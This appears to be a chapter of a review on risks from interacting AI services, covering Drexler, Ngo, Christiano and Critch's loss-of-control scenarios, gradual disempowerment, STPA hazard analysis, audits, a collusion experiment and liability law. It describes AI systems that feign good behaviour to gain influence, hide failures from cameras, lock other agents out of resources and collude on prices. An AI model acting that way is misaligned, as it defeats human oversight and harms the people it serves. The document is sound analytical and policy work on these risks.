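The best-known account of such a world is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, pointed out that AI systems provide services, such as translating a text, and expected developers to automate more and more of them. Eventually they would automate AI research itself, so one service would be to create new services. When no existing system could do a task, this service would train a new system or combine several existing ones. Together the services could do anything a general intelligence could, without any of them pursuing its own goals across all those tasks. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

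He thought it safer mainly because each task has limits. The classic argument for danger is that almost any open-ended goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve more later. Suppose developers train a translation service to finish one document within two minutes, with a penalty for the computing power it uses. Using a second data centre would only lower its score, and it would gain nothing from still running tomorrow. The service might need to know a great deal about law or medicine to translate well, but that knowledge would not give it a wider aim.

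Separate services are easier to oversee because developers can limit the information each one receives and set some to criticise the plans of others. Drexler argued that collusion between services would be fragile and easy to disrupt. He also expected competition to give organisations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

He did not claim that the result would be safe. Services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new powers and make addictive products. He also wanted more research into what might make a system of services start to behave like an agent.

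### Why agents might win anyway

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he doubted that this arrangement would last, because services get harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while a combination of weaker services would have more trouble competing with one unified agent.

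Some work doesn't divide neatly into tasks. Ngo gave the example of his own essay. As he wrote, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so a single system that had them all might be cheaper than many separate ones.

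Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. A company has little reason to keep paying a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice or on how another system carries it out. The services could then merge into a system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

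Drexler replied to such objections that a unified agent only looks simpler because its complexity is hidden inside a single system. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah still expected developers to build services first and gradually replace them with more integrated systems as computing power and data grew.

In 2020, Vojtěch Kovařík and several colleagues looked for technical problems they could study in Drexler's model. They found they first had to define "service" and "task", so Kovařík wrote an introduction to the subject that proposed definitions, types of model and research questions. It covered services provided by people as well as by AI, since a company or a government office can also be seen as a cluster of services. The open questions included how errors spread between services, whether a formal definition could separate a tool from an agent, and whether the market would favour general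 systems over narrow ones.

Shah objected that many of the listed problems, such as unemployment, needed economists or political theorists more than AI researchers. Kovařík accepted that the list might be too broad, but thought that automation would cause many old social problems to take a new form. One of the colleagues, Jan Kulveit, helped found the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague in 2022. One of the group's first three projects was on "ecosystems of AI services", in which no single agent is powerful enough to take over.

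### How the forecast has held up

Language models have proved both sides partly right. Drexler expected specialised systems, but one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, much as Ngo's argument about shared abilities suggests. Four years after his report, Drexler conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw less value in them.

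The way people use these models is closer to his forecast. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published by January 2026, argues that the leading systems combine many components and that most "agents" carry out assigned tasks instead of pursuing their own projects. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, likewise argues that general ability may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it.

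The safety claims have held up less well than the forecast. Drexler still holds that bounded tasks do not lead a system to seize resources or protect itself. But in Anthropic's shared-server experiment, some agents locked the others out, even though each agent's only task was to convert a program. Taking control of whatever a task requires can help an agent complete it, even when the task has a clear end. Newer models mostly reached truces, so this tendency depends on training as well as on the task.

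Drexler's defence against collusion relies on competing systems that check one another. If their errors overlap as much as those of the models Kim and colleagues compared, they offer less protection than the same number of systems with independent errors would.

### Control lost without a rebel system

Even if every service stays within its task, the whole economy may drift away from what people want. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways this could happen if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

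The first extends the problem of proxies to all of society. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, but badly for goals that are not, such as preventing crime. As AI improves, this gap widens. A police force's systems might reduce complaints at first by solving cases and later by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. For a while, people would correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the corrections would become too complex for people to design, and people would hand that job to systems that also pursue something measurable. Facebook's handling of the proposed repairs to its ranking was a small-scale example.

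In the second, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well while that earns them more responsibility, so selecting the best-behaved systems doesn't remove them. A war or natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures that people could not recover from. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more weight on competition. His main story, the "production web", runs as follows:

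1. Rival software firms sell management assistants that study a company's accounts and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so most of them hand over more decisions, in some cases including the chief executive's.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster with one another than with anyone else. Those in materials, construction and utilities come to need nothing from outside their own network, and one of them develops software that improves the management assistants.
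4. The network sells people goods at very low prices. Its companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on.
5. Company directors begin to doubt that the companies still serve people. They can't make a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and the goods are cheap.
6. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the network for basic needs and cannot shut it down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

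The process reinforces itself at the third step, because better software makes the network faster and puts more pressure on the companies outside it. In Critch's other versions, companies automate engineers before managers, or the banks automate themselves and survive, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Reforming or closing one company would therefore achieve little unless governments also reduced the competitive pressure on the others.

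The first two steps resemble the automation dilemma of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. The last step is a much bigger leap, because people own these companies and the story does not explain why the companies stop working for their owners.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

Christiano made this objection in the discussion that followed. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade quickly and produce as much as it could, but it would then pay them the proceeds and work hard to secure food or oxygen if either ran short. The systems in Critch's story could do much better for the people they serve and know it, so Christiano called them "very misaligned". He thought solving intent alignment would prevent this disaster, though not every danger from AI.

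Christiano wrote a similar story, in which people train AI systems to produce results that will look good afterwards. Some of the systems guarding a city let invaders take it over, as long as the security cameras keep showing that all is well. He made the same diagnosis of this story, saying that every machine in it was misaligned because each was trying to make things look good, whether or not people got what they wanted.

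Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, each company's directors at first meet regularly with their automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. Each board wants all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also noted that small errors can compound, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is almost zero. Christiano replied that a system which keeps directors satisfied while drifting from what they really want is exactly what alignment research aims to prevent.

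Much therefore depends on how far supervision slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has its directors review the AI's important decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other skips the reviews and grows by 6%. After 20 years the supervised company has 45% of their combined business. If skipping the reviews let the other company grow by 20% a year, the supervised company would have only about 6%. Neither Christiano nor Critch had measurements of the real difference. Christiano expected preserving human values to be a very small disadvantage. Critch agreed about the long run but thought the early advantage of ignoring those values could be large.

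### Aligned agents with opposed clients

Christiano's reply works for the production web as Critch wrote it, but it does not show that fixing each system is always enough to prevent bad results when the systems interact. Vanessa Kosoy, who shared his doubts about the story, noted that AI systems faithful to different users might still produce a result that is bad for all of them. In the automation dilemma, each firm's software could advise it perfectly and both would still lose money. The restaurant assistants and the two countries' defence systems can fail in the same way.

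A defender of Christiano's view could say that aligned agents would warn their clients and negotiate a solution. That would help with the restaurant bookings, where everyone gains from a limit. It would help less in the automation dilemma, where the firms need a tax or a rule that somebody else enforces. It would help drivers buying petrol least, because the pricing software serves the station owners and nobody represents the drivers.

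War is the most dangerous case. In one scenario from the discussion, two countries' faithful military AI systems make hair-trigger threats based on honest forecasts that these will deter an attack, and a crisis then sets both off. A sceptic replied that systems powerful enough to earn such trust should be good at forecasting this danger. But leaders might trust a system because it performs well on other tasks, and such performance was a poor guide in the team experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues.

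These cases show that parts that work well on their own can produce bad results together, but not that people would permanently lose control. In most of them, an outside authority could still change the rules, so it matters whether that authority would remain accountable to people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a world of narrow services might not stay under human control. People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators has a reason to educate them and keep their consent, even if it holds no elections.

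In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so people mostly produce things for other people. If AI did nearly all the work, a strike would stop very little of it, and people without wages would have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Losing one source of influence would also make it harder to protect another. Voters might demand that AI profits support people's incomes, for example, but the companies could spend part of those profits on lobbying and persuasion.

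Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture as AI systems write, select and spread more of it. Their small, early example is Sydney, an emotional, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then adopt it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

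People could lose influence without it feeling like a crisis. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before the last tasks are automated. People might also stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

All this assumes AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, so today's credit scores and pricing tools could not cause a gradual loss of control by themselves. The concern does apply to Drexler's comprehensive services. Keeping each service within its task would not prevent the loss of control, because people would lose influence once they were no longer needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional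 risk involving many agents, and suggests that much of the remedy will lie in how society integrates AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

### Owners, voters and governments push back

The sociological objection is that people would not remain passive for decades while this happened. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that this has changed the course of past technologies. Expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can make a sound bank fail.

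This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it would weaken as people lost economic power, and Jedlička's historical examples come from periods when armies and factories still needed people. Jedlička also thinks the conflict could have several outcomes, some of them violent, and does not predict a smooth recovery.

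Governments also have more power than they do in Critch's story. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, argued that a few large states could force companies to slow down, and would have strong reason to if trustworthy AI advisers warned their leaders that those leaders were about to die. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system. Both figures are personal judgements, and he said they had fallen over the previous three years as researchers and governments paid more attention.

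Drexler thinks that AI could make cooperation between states more attractive. Suppose it increases the world's resources a thousandfold. A country that kept a half share would see its resources double about ten times. Trying to take 90% instead would add less than one further doubling, and the country would risk losing everything. This gives governments a reason to avoid reckless gambles, but the reason is weaker for a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone.

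Competition often serves people well, too. Christiano doubted that economies had stopped serving human goals, since most of what companies make for one another eventually goes into things people want. Critch himself wrote that some self-sustaining processes are good, and he supported a proposal for firms to compete at regulating AI.

People have already made some corrections, such as circuit breakers for individual shares, the work on the hospital score's bias and New York's law on rent software. In each case they still had the money, votes or legal standing to insist on a change. Corrections could also be slow, and about three years passed between the first tenants' lawsuits against RealPage and its settlement with the Justice Department. In the fastest version of Critch's story, the automated economy gets beyond human control in less time.

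## Testing combined systems and assigning responsibility for them

Most of the corrections described so far, such as circuit breakers and New York's law on rent software, came after the damage. Finding such faults earlier requires someone to examine the services together, but often nobody has both the access and the duty to do so.

### Why separate tests fall short

Suppose 20 services operate in the same market. Testing each one alone takes 20 tests, but there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 groups of three. If two versions of each service are in use, the number of pairs to test rises to 760.

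Many of these services will never affect one another, so engineers could concentrate on the ones that exchange data. If each service exchanges data with three others, there are 30 connections to test. But testing only those connections would miss services that affect each other only through a shared resource, such as a road.

The other services also usually belong to someone else. Neither bookseller on Amazon could have run its rival's pricing program in a test. Even a test of every service together can go out of date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens of them for scarce slots, and the others may have changed their strategies.

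### Hazard analysis of two controllers

Engineers can look for dangerous combinations on paper before they build or run anything. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on some process, receives feedback about it and chooses its next action from the information it holds. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps:

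1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each action a controller can take, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

In the example of the Amazon outage of October 2025, the loss is that customers can't use the database, and the hazard is that the database has no valid address. The control structure includes two Enactor programs that can both change the same address records, and neither controls the other. The handbook warns that controllers in this arrangement may act on wrong assumptions about each other. The third step is to consider four ways an action can be unsafe.

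| Type of unsafe action | Example for an Enactor |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to act | It doesn't apply a new plan after the machines in the old one have gone out of service |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | It deletes the plan that is in use |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | It applies an old plan after the other Enactor has applied a newer one |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops halfway through replacing the addresses |

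The second and third rows together describe the outage. In the fourth step, an analyst would ask how an Enactor could apply an old plan, and one answer is that its check had gone out of date before it acted. That suggests requiring an Enactor to recheck a plan's age when applying it and never to delete the plan in use. Either requirement would have interrupted the sequence of events. These requirements are easy to see in hindsight, but STPA requires analysts to consider late and out-of-order actions for every controller, so it would at least have raised the question.

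*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for AI partly because a loss can occur while every component in a control loop is working properly. The main drawback is the labour required. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), analysing a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce a list of 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios.

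Amazon owned both Enactors, so its engineers could have analysed them together. A bookseller could have analysed only its own program, but it could still have asked what would happen if the rival's price depended on its own. It would have noticed that its program got no feedback about whether anyone was buying. A rule against repeated price rises without a sale would have stopped the price from climbing, even if the seller knew nothing about its rival's formula.

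This works because a seller regards an unsellable book as a loss, but the owner of a petrol station would not count higher margins as one. Leveson and Thomas let analysts include any stakeholder's losses, and regulators or customers can help define them, so the result depends on whom the analysts consult.

Systems that learn need further analysis because their abilities and uses change. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI by adding scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use makes the existing safeguards inadequate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires the system to detect when a model's abilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were designed for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

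### Simulations and joint tests

Hazard analysis can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Researchers estimate this by running the services together in an isolated test environment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then making the setting more realistic. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or contradictory data, and see whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse.

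The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test needs many repetitions. If a pair of services fails in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 services this way would take about 57,000 runs. Simulating all 20 services at once avoids testing each pair separately, but the result applies only to that mix, and it may be hard to tell which services caused a failure.

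Making the simulated rivals realistic is harder. A company can use copies of its own agent as stand-ins, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so the test may exaggerate some problems and miss others. Reid and colleagues prefer joint tests, in which each organisation enters its real agents in a shared environment and sees the results. They suggest making participation a condition of using a marketplace. Rivals would otherwise have little reason to expose their systems, particularly if the test might reveal that they were all profiting from high prices.

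### Audits that follow people across institutions

An auditor can also start with the people affected. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records results in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each system. A cell contains 1 if that system failed that person and 0 if not. An ordinary audit averages a column to get one system's error rate. The paper also checks each row to find people whom every system failed.

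They illustrate the difference with three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no two companies reject the same candidate, all ten get at least two offers. Separate audits of the companies would find the same error rate in both cases.

Toups and colleagues applied the method to commercial systems that analysed text, faces and speech between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken commands, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of about 22%, 26% and 47%, though not necessarily in that order. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on

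0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of the recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%. Some recordings may simply have been harder to recognise, and the independent baseline makes no allowance for this.

Improving one system did little for the cases that all three got wrong. Across the datasets, both rivals also made 27% of the errors that an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. Amazon's system, for example, corrected 303 errors in judging whether a text was positive or negative, and none of these were errors that both rivals had also made. A company can therefore report real progress without helping the people whom every system fails.

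To audit hiring in this way, researchers need to recognise the same applicant at different employers, because a study of one employer cannot show whether a rejection there predicts a rejection elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could do so because the vendor pymetrics gave each applicant a unique ID. Their data agreement also barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research. Researchers who send out fictitious applications can see replies from many employers, but not how the employers reached their decisions.

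Their audit still covered only one vendor's records. Bommasani and colleagues' earlier measure of systemic rejection also allows each system to perform a different task, so an auditor could in principle follow someone from a lender to an insurer to an employer. That would require linking sensitive records that these institutions normally keep separate, which creates a privacy risk. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create more ways to conduct independent research.

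### One authority or several

All the tests and audits described above depend on who can get access. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute organised their August 2026 report for the Australian government around this idea. The report sorts groups of AI agents by the rules that all their operators share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can test the whole group, require agents to pass information in a fixed format, keep a complete log and shut everything down. Failures still occur, but the organisation has the authority to deal with them.

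Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents to a shared environment and accept common rules, as in an online marketplace. None of them can inspect or stop the others' agents. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee, giving the quantity as "18" and the delivery date as "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The message is in the correct format and each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so the organisations need to agree on units and date order as well as the message format.

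Other remedies at this level include a shared log that no participant can secretly alter and a delay before large purchases become final. The rules also have to be compulsory when participants profit from a failure. A seller whose agent has learned to collude profits from the high prices, so the marketplace has to look for suspicious patterns across all the sellers.

*Open environments* have no common authority. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker, and either to restrict its own agents to narrow tasks or to rely on voluntary systems for checking identity and reputation. Those systems are still immature. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. A reputation system that treated each agent as independent would be easy to manipulate there.

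A company can move from one category to another without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation. This may soon matter more. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents across different parts of their business deliberately, and they tightly restricted any agents that dealt with customers.

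The report lists possible controls for organisations to choose from but does not establish which work best. It is clearer about the limits of what one organisation can do. For example, no single company can halt a failure that is spreading through several platforms, and it is uncertain what legal protection a company would have if it tried.

### Rules with penalties in a simulated market

The *Institutional AI* paper that sets out the general framework argues for a shared authority that governs groups of agents with public rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties, instead of relying only on training each agent to behave well. The companion *Institutional AI* paper tested this proposal in a simulated market.

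Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by dividing the market between them. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the firms' instructions, and a program that monitored the market and penalised firms that appeared to be dividing it.

The penalties followed a published "governance graph", a chart of each firm's possible standings and the events that move it between them. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could regain good standing by changing its behaviour. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

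p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $1,000 and has a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty must cost at least $4,000.

| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
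| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place. Penalties reduced the score for all six combinations of models tested. The threat of penalties was not enough on its own, since the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across the 90 runs.

The result probably overstates how well the penalties would protect customers. The program monitored specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two quantities to score collusion. The firms therefore had a direct incentive to improve their scores, but prices might not have improved as much as the scores did. Total profits fell by 16%, but some of that was the fines. The paper acknowledges that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market with only two firms is a narrow test. A real version would also need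 an authority that can fine both firms, which exists in a marketplace but not in an open environment.

### Liability when no single system is at fault

Someone who sues over a harm usually has to show who caused it. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to this when several agents are involved. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps with the first two.

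The restaurant bookings are an example of this. If 50 assistants each book and then cancel one of a restaurant's 50 tables, each user has caused a fiftieth of the loss and done nothing unusual. The restaurant would gain little by suing any of them. A cancellation fee agreed at booking would recover the loss without proof of fault. Reid and colleagues similarly advise organisations to decide in advance who will be responsible for each part of a system. They leave open how far existing legal doctrines cover such cases.

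Many legal systems let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several parties who caused it, but generally only if each of them did something wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of negligence. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, including connected ones. But the directive mainly covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a driver who overpaid for petrol or an applicant whom every employer rejected.

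### Duties that reach beyond one system

Some laws require companies to look for wider harm before anyone sues. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks of their services, including effects on elections, fundamental rights and mental health. They must consider how their recommendation systems contribute, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The assessment covers the interaction between a recommendation system, its users and the people who write for them. But each company assesses its own service, and the act does not require rival platforms to test their combined effects.

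The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The act gives providers no general right to inspect those other systems. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but petrol pricing is not on the list. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

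Separate rules in the act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for those developers, published in 2025, includes collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider.

American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, are narrower. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Neither law would apply to two booksellers running simple pricing rules. An interaction between AI services could fall under the California law if a frontier model contributed to a catastrophe, but the law does not require developers to test how their models behave alongside other companies'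 services.
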